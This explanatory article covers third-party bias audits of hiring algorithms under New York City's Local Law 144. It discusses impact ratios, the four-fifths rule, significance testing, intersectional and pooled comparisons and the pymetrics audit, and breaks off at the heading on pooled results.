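# Third-party bias audits of algorithms by race and gender

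## What a bias audit is and who sells it

A bias audit checks whether an algorithm's results or errors differ between groups of people, such as races or genders. Employers use algorithms to sort job applications, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit. The companies that sell or use these systems increasingly pay outside firms to audit them. Most of the evidence about these audits comes from hiring in the United States. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary.

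PwC (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, published one of these summaries as a customer rather than as an auditor. It was preparing to introduce an automated tool in its own hiring and hired an outside firm, which it does not name, to do the audit. The audit used PwC's records of 95,715 applications from June 2025 to early April 2026, which included the applicants' sex and race, where known, and whether each application had passed. Incomplete applications and those flagged for manual review were excluded. Among the rest, 78.53% of men and 76.32% of women had passed. The gaps by race were wider, with 86.17% of White applicants and 70.27% of Asian applicants passing. A group's impact ratio is its pass rate divided by that of the most successful group. The ratio was 0.97 for women and 0.81 for Asian applicants, just above the 0.8 threshold below which American enforcement agencies have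 traditionally seen evidence of a problem.

The published result is little more than one table with a few paragraphs above it. The tool was not yet in use, so the figures describe past applications. PwC doesn't break the results down by job or explain why Asian applicants, who made up half of those whose race was recorded, passed less often. Even a bare count like this is useful, because without it nobody outside the company would have known about the gap.

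### Internal, contracted and uninvited audits

The firm that PwC engaged was working under contract. Other audits are done by a company's own staff or by uninvited outsiders. Amazon's staff found that an in-house résumé-screening tool was biased against women, and the company eventually shut it down. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* recounts that the public learned of this only some years later, from a Reuters reporter. In 2016, ProPublica's journalists analysed, uninvited, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than White ones.

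All of these count as audits under the definition proposed in *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024): an independent assessment of an identified system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone to account. Auditors count as independent here if they are separate enough from the team that built the system, so a company's own employees can audit its product.

Writers disagree about what "third-party" means. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classes a company's own team as first-party auditors, contractors as second-party, and only people with no contract, such as ProPublica, as third-party. Under that definition, PwC bought a second-party audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows older audit trades, where a third party is an ostensibly independent body that someone has engaged to do the audit, and where uninvited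 work by journalists and academics is by convention not an audit. Deborah Raji co-wrote both papers, and the second acknowledges that the terminology is unsettled.

Instead of first-, second- and third-party labels, Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", even the independent auditors that European law requires the largest online platforms to hire. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) classes audit firms, researchers and civil society groups alike as "external". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) uses the terms both ways, calling an audit that a company commissions from outsiders "second-party" but describing New York's paid audits as a "third-party" regime.

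The definition matters because "third-party audit" is also a selling point. When pymetrics, a vendor of hiring assessments, promoted a peer-reviewed study of its system as a third-party audit, many researchers in the field objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees had co-written it. In the market, and in most writing about New York's law, a third-party auditor is anyone outside both the vendor, which sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions, even if one of them pays for the audit. This broad meaning is the practical one for describing the trade, since auditors nearly always have a client.

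### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

An employer can break American discrimination law in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race or sex, for example by setting women a higher pass mark. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but has unequal effects, and a court can find it unlawful without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the same distinction for algorithms, between process and outcome, and points out that an outcome can look fair when the process is not. A model might favour women on one feature of their applications and penalise them on another, so that the two effects cancel, men and women pass at equal rates, and a table like PwC's shows nothing wrong.

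A disparate impact claim over hiring has three steps. Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, twenty years after the Supreme Court first accepted such claims. Suppose a warehouse requires every applicant to lift 40 kilograms, and far fewer women than men can do it.

1. The applicant shows the disparity, and shows that this particular practice causes it.
2. The employer defends the practice as related to the job and necessary to the business. Here it would argue that warehouse work involves heavy lifting.
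3. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. If no box in the building weighs more than 20 kilograms, a 20-kilogram test would do.

Most of the audits sold in the United States deal only with the first step. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) say in *Auditing Work* that New York's version would be better called a disparate impact audit, since it measures only that form of bias. They also warn that parts of an employer's selection process may still be illegal even if its impact ratio is above 0.8, which usually creates a presumption that its outcomes are not discriminatory. A ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny and often calls for a justification. Some auditors ask for that justification themselves. The audit firm BABL AI, whose *Summary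 of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers a tool made by the vendor Eightfold, requires its client to account for any ratio below 0.8. The client has to explain where the disparity may have come from, but does not have to show that the tool picks people who go on to do the job well, which is the main question in the second step.

The two branches of the law can also conflict. A vendor that finds a disparity may want to adjust its model with the affected group in mind, but that adjustment can itself look like disparate treatment. Frida Polli, then chief executive of pymetrics, raised this concern with Costanza-Chock and colleagues about corrections aimed at combinations of race and sex.

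### Which groups the auditors count

An auditor has to choose which groups to compare, and in the United States a federal form has largely settled the choice. Larger private employers file a yearly headcount, the EEO-1 report, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces much of workplace civil rights law. New York's rules borrow the form's categories, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain. There are seven for race and ethnicity:

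- Hispanic or Latino
- White
- Black or African American
- Asian
- Native American or Alaska Native
- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
- two or more races

The sex categories are male and female. Auditors must also combine these with the seven race and ethnicity categories, which makes fourteen groups, such as Asian women and Black men. Anyone who is Hispanic or Latino is counted in that category regardless of race, so the other six include only people who are not Hispanic or Latino.

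This scheme has no category for people who are neither male nor female, or for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. "Asian" includes people with origins in India, China and the Philippines, so the table could not show whether one of those groups did much worse than the others among PwC's 41,715 Asian applicants. The scheme also omits age, disability and religion, although federal law protects all three. BABL AI's list of what it left out of the Eightfold audit also includes national origin, pregnancy, sexual orientation and veteran status.

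Audits also omit some groups that are listed on the form because those groups are small. PwC had no data on Native American or Pacific Islander applicants, and New York lets auditors skip the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Alex Vaughan, the chief science officer of pymetrics, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the company left out transgender and intersex people because the law did not require clients to test for very small groups and the samples would be too small. Sampling is a real problem, but habit and legal minimums probably explain as much. Small samples don't explain why audits leave out age, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every New York audit reported on exactly the categories the law requires.

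### How the trade grew

Audits that companies had not requested made the subject famous. Two years after ProPublica's investigation, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and Microsoft Research tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces by gender, and found that all of them worked better on men and on people with lighter skin. Specialist firms selling similar audits to willing companies appeared between about 2016 and 2020. They included Parity AI and the best-known firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which the mathematician Cathy O'Neil runs. HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments, hired ORCAA, while pymetrics went to researchers at Northeastern University.

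In 2020 Tech Brew's *Algorithms Are Everywhere. How Are We Fighting Their Bias?* found no clear leader among the sellers of bias audits, which were either small companies founded by data scientists and engineers or big consultancies with an auditing arm. In 2019 one of the consultancies, Accenture, worked for a Belgian public agency that was about to deploy a model for rationing help to the unemployed. The model predicted how likely a person was to find work within six weeks and gave priority to those with the poorest chances. Data scientists from the agency and Accenture examined the model together and found racial and gender bias, which they had more or less expected. They also found an unexpected bias against younger people with short work histories.

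Other sellers came from fields that already counted people by race and sex. Employers facing discrimination suits had long hired labour economists and industrial psychologists to compare pass rates, and banks had hired statisticians to look for racial gaps in their lending. Firms with this background treated an algorithm as another selection procedure. One such firm is DCI Consulting Group, a human resources consultancy. Its *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which the drug company Pfizer posted, uses results from several employers.

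Software companies and law firms have also entered the market. Brookings lists Fiddler, Arthur and Weights & Biases as firms that sold tools for monitoring algorithms, and several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed worked for makers of governance software, which helps a company document its systems and track its legal duties. The large accounting firms have been less visible, although Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed an AI ethics lead at Deloitte's British arm as a contracted auditor. When Groves and colleagues did their fieldwork, in 2023 and early 2024, the management consultancies that were selling AI audits under other laws, such as the European rules for online platforms, were not doing New York's hiring audits.

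*Who Audits the Auditors?* was the first broad survey of this activity. It catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations, and drew on 152 replies to a questionnaire sent to contacts at every organisation and on interviews with ten leading figures. The catalogue includes advocacy groups, academics and regulators, so 189 is not the number of firms selling audits. Only 56 of the respondents had ever taken part in an audit, 16 of them as contractors.

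Those auditors had no common method, and only 7% followed a standardised framework with a standard set of tools. When asked for a link to their audit process, only seven of 43 could offer any documentation and only four could offer results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. Four in five had recommended changes that were never made. They ranked cost and the reluctance of potential clients as their two biggest obstacles. Liz O'Sullivan, then chief executive of Parity, said many companies' lawyers thought it safer not to know how much a model discriminated. The sample was small and mostly American, and the auditors replied before New York's law took effect, so the survey is best read as describing the trade just before anyone was required to use auditors.

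Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities and do not sell audits, came closest to a later count of auditors. They spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published under New York's law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits, done by 11 auditors on tools from 22 vendors. The count leaves out firms whose clients all keep their results private and firms that work only in lending or only outside New York, so the trade has at least 11 auditors.

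### What the client buys

Groves and colleagues grouped the services their interviewees sold into four types. Some firms prepare a client's data and paperwork for an audit. Others carry out the audit and write the report, or then advise the client on reducing any disparity found. A few certify that another party's audit was done properly. Many firms sell more than one of these services, which raises questions about their independence. Two interviewees said the broader advisory work paid better than the audit, which a client may want only once or once a year.

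Because of New York City's law, auditors now sell the yearly renewal as a separate product. Pymetrics has BABL AI audit its assessment annually, according to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary that the bank Standard Chartered posts for applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a tool that runs the city's required tests automatically. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino both work for Eticas, the company that built the tool.

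The law requires employers to have the audit, but vendors often buy it because one audit can then serve many customers. The trading firm Jump Trading has posted BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), the same report that Eightfold commissioned. The audited model scores how well a candidate matches a job, from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

The Eightfold report gives a fair idea of what a client pays for. It opens with a signed letter of opinion in the style of a financial audit, followed by a page of verdicts, with a PASS for the measurement of disparate impact, for governance, for risk assessment and overall. The criteria and the tables of rates and ratios come next. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and the auditor, BABL AI, inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees and watched some of the procedures. The report explicitly says that the audit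 did not certify the model as "bias-free".

One of the criteria Eightfold passed is that its impact ratios be calculated correctly. In the gender table, 62.4% of applications from women and 59.9% of those from men scored above the median. The ratio for men is therefore 0.96, but the table lists it as 0.932.

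## Measuring differences between groups

An impact ratio like the one in Eightfold's table takes two steps to calculate. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the system advances. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 of them get an interview, to borrow an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), their selection rate is 40%. The second step is the division:

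impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The group with the highest selection rate has a ratio of 1, and every other group has a ratio between 0 and 1. Under the four-fifths rule, which American enforcement agencies adopted in the 1970s, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a shortfall large enough to warrant scrutiny.

The result depends on whether the auditor counts passes or failures. In PwC's audit, the pass rate for Asian applicants was just over four-fifths of the rate for White applicants, but Asian applicants failed more than twice as often, at 29.73% against 13.83%. American practice is to compare pass rates, which makes the four-fifths rule lenient towards tools that pass most people. A tool that passes at least 80% of every group can't have a ratio below 0.8, even if it rejects one group ten times as often as another.

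Auditors can also subtract one rate from the other, but this is a different test from the ratio. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between two rates. Selection rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 0.05, well within that limit, but their impact ratio is 0.5, below the four-fifths minimum of 0.8.

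### Size and significance

An impact ratio does not show how many people it is based on. In a group of ten applicants, one person's result changes the selection rate by ten percentage points. To check whether chance could explain a gap, an auditor can add a significance test, commonly the pooled two-proportion z-test.

The test starts from the assumption that the tool passes both groups at the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that shared rate is the pooled rate p, which is everyone who passed in either group divided by everyone who applied. From p and the group sizes the auditor works out the standard error, a measure of how far apart two such groups typically land by luck. Dividing the observed gap by the standard error gives z:

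z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants. If the underlying rates are equal, z falls outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. By convention, a result outside that range is statistically significant.

Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, which is below four-fifths. The pooled rate is 88 ÷ 200 = 0.44, the standard error comes to about 0.07, and z is 0.12 ÷ 0.07, or about 1.7. Two groups with the same underlying rate would end up at least this far apart roughly 9% of the time, so the auditor can't rule out chance. Changing the numbers changes the verdict:

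| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 1.7 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 5.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 50% and 47% | 0.94 | 4.2 | No | Yes |

The first result does not rule out bias. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 points in the women's favour to about 26 points against them, so the data are consistent with both equal treatment and a severe disparity. With about 130 applicants in each group, the difference between the same two rates would have been statistically significant.

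In the third case, the gap is only three points, but chance would almost never produce one that large. A significance test can't show whether three points are worth acting on. With tens of thousands of applicants, as PwC had, even a one-point gap can be statistically significant. Both figures are reported because the ratio measures the size of the disparity, while z measures how easily chance could have produced it.

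Researchers disagree about how to combine the two. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the recommendations that pymetrics' models made for 1,746 positions, and counts adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Only the middle row of the table meets both conditions. Ferrara and colleagues would drop the fixed threshold and treat any statistically significant gap as a violation, which would add the third row. Their approach suits a researcher looking for evidence of unequal treatment, but it seems less useful to an employer deciding what to fix first, because in a large enough dataset nearly every group will differ significantly from some other.

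### How small is too small

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how large a group must be for any test to find a disparity. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections for a significant result. Eight are not enough, because chance alone produces eight or more in over 5% of such groups. If the tool rejects 90% of applicants, as one screening for a popular job might, even the rejection of every member of a group is not significant unless the group has at least 35 members.

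The z-test becomes unreliable with so few people. Ferrara and colleagues use a version of it only if there are at least 30 passes and 30 failures both inside the group and outside it. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts with a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the observed counts, and draws thousands of pairs of rates consistent with the result. If the middle 95% of the differences within those pairs excludes zero, they treat the group as disadvantaged or advantaged.

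They compared this approach with a fixed limit of ten percentage points on two standard research datasets, one of them the reoffending data that ProPublica had analysed. They split each dataset at random twenty times, trained a model on one part and audited it on the rest. For one small group in the reoffending data, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in roughly half of the splits, so the result depended on which people were in the test set. The statistical test found the evidence insufficient every time. In the other dataset, which covers incomes in the US census, the fixed limit missed a gap in a large group that the test found significant.

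The statistical approach better reflects the uncertainty in results for small groups, but it does little to detect disparities that affect them. Bommasani and colleagues exclude positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race, and expect to undercount adverse impact as a result. An auditor can wait for more data or pool data from several jobs and employers, although pooling can hide a disparity in any one of them.

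### Intersectional groups and many comparisons

A disparity can also vanish when an auditor looks at race and sex one at a time. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Black | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and White applicants, so every ratio in the separate tables is 1. But White women and Black men have an intersectional ratio of 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, and the gap is statistically significant (z ≈ 2.8). New York requires the intersectional calculation, which IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*, written by practising auditors, describes as going beyond the EEOC's own practice.

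Combining sex and race produces smaller groups and more comparisons. An invented example in the city's rule shows both effects. Every ratio for sex alone or race alone is above 0.8. Among the fourteen intersectional groups, White men have the highest selection rate, 52.2%, and only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. That ratio is based on 17 women, 7 of whom the tool selected. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90, and z is only about 0.9. Black men, with 95 of 226 selected, pass with a ratio of 0.806, even though the evidence of a difference is stronger for them, with a z of about 2.5.

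Even the result for Black men needs caution, because it is the most extreme of thirteen comparisons with White men. Each extra comparison increases the chance of finding a large gap by luck. Using the group with the highest selection rate as the benchmark adds to the problem, since that group has often been lucky. If a tool passes half of every group in the long run, and fourteen groups of 100 applicants each use it, the highest selection rate will typically be near 59% and the lowest near 41%. The impact ratio between those two groups will be about 0.7, even though the tool has no underlying disparity.

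The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is a common remedy. The auditor converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the underlying rates were equal, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the auditor looks for the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k ÷ m, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to about 5%. In the city's example, m is 13, so the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.004 to qualify on its own. The p-value for Black men is about 0.014, and none of the thirteen gaps is significant after the correction.

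Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a large difference in real data. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of the 772 positions with enough data before the correction, and in 10.6% after it. For Hispanic applicants the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so chance could account for most of the apparent adverse impact against them. They use the corrected figures for their main results but add that the uncorrected ones may be equally relevant to enforcement, because a regulator may choose to investigate only certain employers. Similarly, an applicant who sues over one job has no obvious reason to discount the evidence about it just because researchers also tested hundreds of others.

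The published New York audits probably contain false alarms of this kind. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. All the low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together. Real disparities may explain much of this pattern, but breakdowns by sex alone also have two large groups, while the others have many small ones.

Auditors also disagree about which groups can serve as the benchmark. By the city's definition no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported one that did, generally because the auditor had excluded some groups when choosing the benchmark. Excluding a very small group can be sensible, because one person's score can change every other group's ratio. In another of the city's invented examples, one of the two top groups consists of four Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too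 and nothing else had changed, the benchmark would have risen from 75% to 100% and every other group's ratio would have dropped by a quarter.

### Tools that give a score

Many tools, like Eightfold's, produce a score and leave the employer to decide how to use it. Because these tools don't pass or fail applicants, New York's auditors use a scoring rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who score above the median of the whole sample. They then divide each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate, as before.

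Even this definition is ambiguous when scores are coarse. No more than half of a sample can score strictly above its median, but the Eightfold audit lists around 60% of applications from both women and men as above it. Scores come in half-point steps, so many candidates probably tie at the median, and counting those ties as "above" would produce figures like these. Lower scores among applicants of unknown gender could also contribute.

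A more serious weakness is that employers rarely interview half of their applicants. If two groups of 1,000 each have 500 members above the median, both scoring rates are 50% and the published audit would show an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, 200 people, and 130 of them come from one group and 70 from the other, the selection rates are 13% and 7%, the ratio is 0.54, and z is about 4.5.

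Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work at Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits, made this criticism in *Local Law 144* before the law took effect. They argue that the city improved on its first draft by comparing groups' median scores instead of their averages, but that auditors were still looking at a single point in the distribution. In one of their theoretical examples, both groups have an average and a median of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviations are 5 and 15, a cutoff of 60 passes about 2% of the first group and 25% of the second. A cutoff of 40 reverses the disadvantage, passing 98% of the first group and 75% of the second. The ratio between the groups' averages or medians is 1 in both cases.

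Their alternative is to calculate the impact ratio at every possible cutoff. Write DI(p) for a group's ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring fraction p of all applicants. They propose two summaries of the resulting curve:

- AucDI = ∫ DI(p) π(p) dp, the average ratio across cutoffs
- PfDI = ∫ 1[DI(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp, the share of cutoffs at which the group's ratio is at least 0.8

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The term 1[…] equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and π(p) weights each cutoff by how likely the employer is to use it. Filippi and colleagues weight all cutoffs equally and suggest 0.8 as a provisional pass mark for both measures.

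They tested the measures on a recruitment company's data, with ten models that had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100. The company passed candidates who scored at least 50, so the researchers could compare the median-based ratio with the ratio at that cutoff. They checked each model for gender and for ethnicity, and in four of these twenty settings the two ratios fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for some group. In three of the four, the group's ratio met the 0.8 threshold at the median but not at the cutoff. The difference was small in one of these, where the ratios for Black candidates were 0.800 and 0.786. It was larger in the other two, which both concerned candidates of two or more races. In one model, their ratio fell from 0.85 at the median to 0.75 at the cutoff. In the fourth setting, the median-based ratio understated the result for Asian candidates, at 0.799 compared with 0.91 at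 the cutoff.

The new measures did only moderately well on the same data. AucDI was 0.83 and 0.84 in the two models for candidates of two or more races, so it would have missed both shortfalls. It averages over every cutoff, including many that no employer would use, and at the most generous ones nearly everyone passes and the ratio is close to 1. PfDI was below 0.8 in all three hidden cases, but also for White candidates in a model where their ratio at the real cutoff was 0.97. Filippi and colleagues say PfDI seems to give more extreme results, and recommend calculating several measures.

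The simplest improvement is to use the real cutoff when there is one, which Filippi and colleagues also prefer. This is harder for a vendor's audit, because customers set different cutoffs for the same tool. Some customers have no cutoff and read down a ranked list until they have enough candidates. For these customers, Filippi and colleagues point to ranking measures, which give most weight to the places near the top.

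### Measures that need to know who was qualified

Comparing selection or scoring rates does not account for whether applicants could do the job. If a larger share of applicants in one group hold a licence that the job requires, a tool that checks licences perfectly will produce unequal rates. Ferrara describes a test of whether rankings are still linked to race or sex after the influence of observable qualifications is removed. Someone still has to decide which qualifications are legitimate, and this is often disputed.

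Auditors can also compare a tool's error rates across groups. For a hiring tool, the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it passes, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects. The technical criterion called "equal opportunity" requires equal false negative rates across groups, and "equalized odds" requires equal false positive rates as well. Calibration requires that, among people with the same score, the same proportion be qualified in every group. For a pass-or-fail tool, the corresponding requirement is that the same proportion of those who pass be qualified in every group.

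All of these sound reasonable, but a tool generally can't satisfy them together if the groups have different base rates, meaning different proportions of qualified applicants. Suppose a tool passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 | 24 |
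| Unqualified applicants who pass | 8 | 14 |
| Share of passes who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

The error rates are equal, but applicants who pass are much less likely to be qualified in group B, because it has more unqualified applicants for the tool to pass by mistake. The selection rates are 56% and 38%, a ratio of 0.68, so the tool falls below the four-fifths threshold even though it is equally accurate for both groups. To make a pass as reliable in group B as in group A without rejecting more qualified people, the tool would have to pass only 4 of group B's 70 unqualified applicants. The false positive rates would then be 20% in group A and about 6% in group B.

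The conflict follows from an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. With b for the base rate and v for the share of passes who are qualified:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same v and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the right-hand side differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The main exception is a tool that never passes an unqualified person. This constraint was central to the dispute over ProPublica's investigation. In response to the journalists' finding about false positives, the vendor said that a given score was about equally predictive for Black and White defendants. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different rates of recorded reoffending.

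Commercial hiring audits rarely use any of these measures, mostly because nobody knows which applicants would do the job well. An employer can see how the people it hired performed but not how those it rejected would have done. For this reason, Filippi and colleagues compare only outcomes. Even the vendor may have no record of who is unqualified. Bommasani and colleagues explain that pymetrics trained each model using at least 50 of the client's current employees as examples of success and random profiles from its own database as the contrast. Some of those random people could presumably have done the job well. The information employers do have, such as managers' ratings, may be biased. If managers underrate women, a tool that reproduces their ratings will seem accurate for both sexes.

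Lenders have a similar problem, since they see defaults only on the loans they grant. Errors are easier to measure in face analysis, where researchers can label each photograph and count the mistakes directly, as the MIT and Microsoft researchers did. In hiring, there is also little outside pressure to measure errors, because New York requires only the rates and ratios.

### The case for keeping four-fifths

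The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note, and it has never been the legal test for discrimination. The federal guideline that contains the rule allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio of 0.85 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio of 0.75 may not if it is based on small numbers.

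Vendors can also design their models to meet a known threshold. Outside researchers who examined seven pymetrics models found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact despite the company's policy of correcting its models in advance. Evidently, a model that passes at the design stage can still fail with real applicants.

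Eticas, where Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work, uses census figures as a benchmark to show its New York clients how close they are to making representative hires. It also checks whether a model's output is more or less skewed than the data that went into it. The census comparison can reveal that few members of a group apply, which an impact ratio can't. But it is a weaker guide to what the tool does, because applicants for a particular job may be very different from the city's population.

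The four-fifths rule is still useful as a first screen. Anyone with a published table, including a rejected applicant or a journalist, can check it in a minute. Because it measures the size of a gap, it does not flag every trivial difference in a large dataset. If a low ratio leads to a significance test and a search for the cause, as it should, the employer faces only a closer look. The rule does the most harm when an auditor treats 0.8 as a pass mark and stops there. Audits of small groups and of tools that pass nearly everyone need the extra calculations from the start.

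The EEOC plans to rescind the federal guideline. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Disparate impact would remain in the statute, so employers would still have reason to look for large gaps. New York City's auditors would also continue to calculate impact ratios, because the city's own rule contains the formula. The rule does not include the 0.8 threshold, and an employer there can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

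## How pooling results can hide a disparity

Suppose an employer uses one tool to fill two jobs, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
| Job Y | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.50 (men) |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

In each job, one sex passes at half the rate of the other, and z is about 5.8, far beyond what chance would plausibly produce. When the data for both jobs are pooled, men and women pass at the same rate. But a woman whom the tool rejected for job X gains nothing from other women's success in job Y, so the federal guidelines on hiring tests apply job by job.

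Pooling can also hide a disparity by diluting it with results from jobs that have none. A tool might screen applicants for ten jobs of equal size. In nine of them it passes 58% of both Black and White applicants, and in the tenth it passes 58% of White applicants and 29% of Black applicants. The impact ratio in the tenth job is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.95. Such dilution is probably more common than exact cancellation, because it only requires that most of the jobs show little or no disparity.

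Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose a tool passes 80% of applicants for job X and 20% for job Y, with no difference between the sexes in either. If 80 men and 20 women apply for X, and 20 men and 80 women apply for Y, then 68% of the men and 32% of the women pass overall. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.47, entirely because more of the women applied for the job with the lower pass rate. A vendor with a fair tool therefore also has reason to want results reported by job.

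The best-documented real case is pymetrics, though the studies of it tested different things. Researchers at Northeastern University audited its software in 2020. The company's own researchers, and later BABL AI, published pooled results that looked fair. Bommasani and colleagues then examined the results job by job.

### The audit of pymetrics' software

People who apply through pymetrics play a set of online games, usually twelve, which the company uses to measure traits such as trust and appetite for risk. For each job it builds a model that scores how closely an applicant's play resembles that of the client's successful employees. Pymetrics promised that every model it released would meet the four-fifths rule. Its data scientists tested each new model on earlier players who had volunteered their race and sex, typically more than 10,000 of them. If any demographic group's impact ratio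 was below 0.8, they retrained the model or abandoned it.

Pymetrics paid the Northeastern team to check whether it kept that promise. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), which reports the results, has four authors from the university and four from the company. The four university authors also wrote up the audit on their own in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). At the company's request, they removed that version's section on how pymetrics trains its models.

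The team also posted its contract on its *Algorithm Audits* page. Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* (2020) set a fee of $104,465, payable to the university. Pymetrics had thirty days to review any publication and could have proprietary information removed, but it had no right to edit the findings or limit their release in any other way. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem during those thirty days and have the publication mention its efforts. According to the page, Christo Wilson, who led the audit, also had to promise not to work for any competitor of pymetrics.

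The contract's work plan defined a model as fair if its impact ratios were at least 0.8, and pymetrics was not to deploy any model that fell short. The auditors agreed not to question this measure and not to look at combinations of race and sex.

The auditors received the code and records for seven models that pymetrics had built for clients and put into use. Pymetrics had picked five at random from the previous six months, and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias testing. Only the seventh came with the data used to train and test it, so it was the only model the auditors could rerun, and they spent most of their time on it.

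The code calculated the four-fifths check correctly for men, women and five racial groups, and no model used race or sex as an input. The auditors then tried to defeat the check, for instance by feeding the system training data with too many White men. The software either produced a model that still met the four-fifths rule or produced no model. Nothing in the software prevented a careless data scientist from skipping the check, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

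The way pymetrics handled missing data could also have distorted the results of the check. When a player left part of a game unfinished, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players, and Black players tended to have more gaps. The auditors filled the gaps in six other ways, and the model still met the four-fifths rule at every cutoff they tried up to the 80th percentile. Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had set out.

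Pymetrics said that it retested its models every year on actual applicants and replaced any that failed. The auditors did not examine these retests, which was an important limit of the audit. They recognized that the test group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, because it consisted of past players who had chosen to state their race and sex. But they considered the retests a reasonable safeguard, so their reassurance depended partly on a procedure they had not checked. They established that pymetrics tested its models before release in the way it claimed. They did not examine how the models then treated real applicants or whether the games predict performance at work.

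### The pooled results

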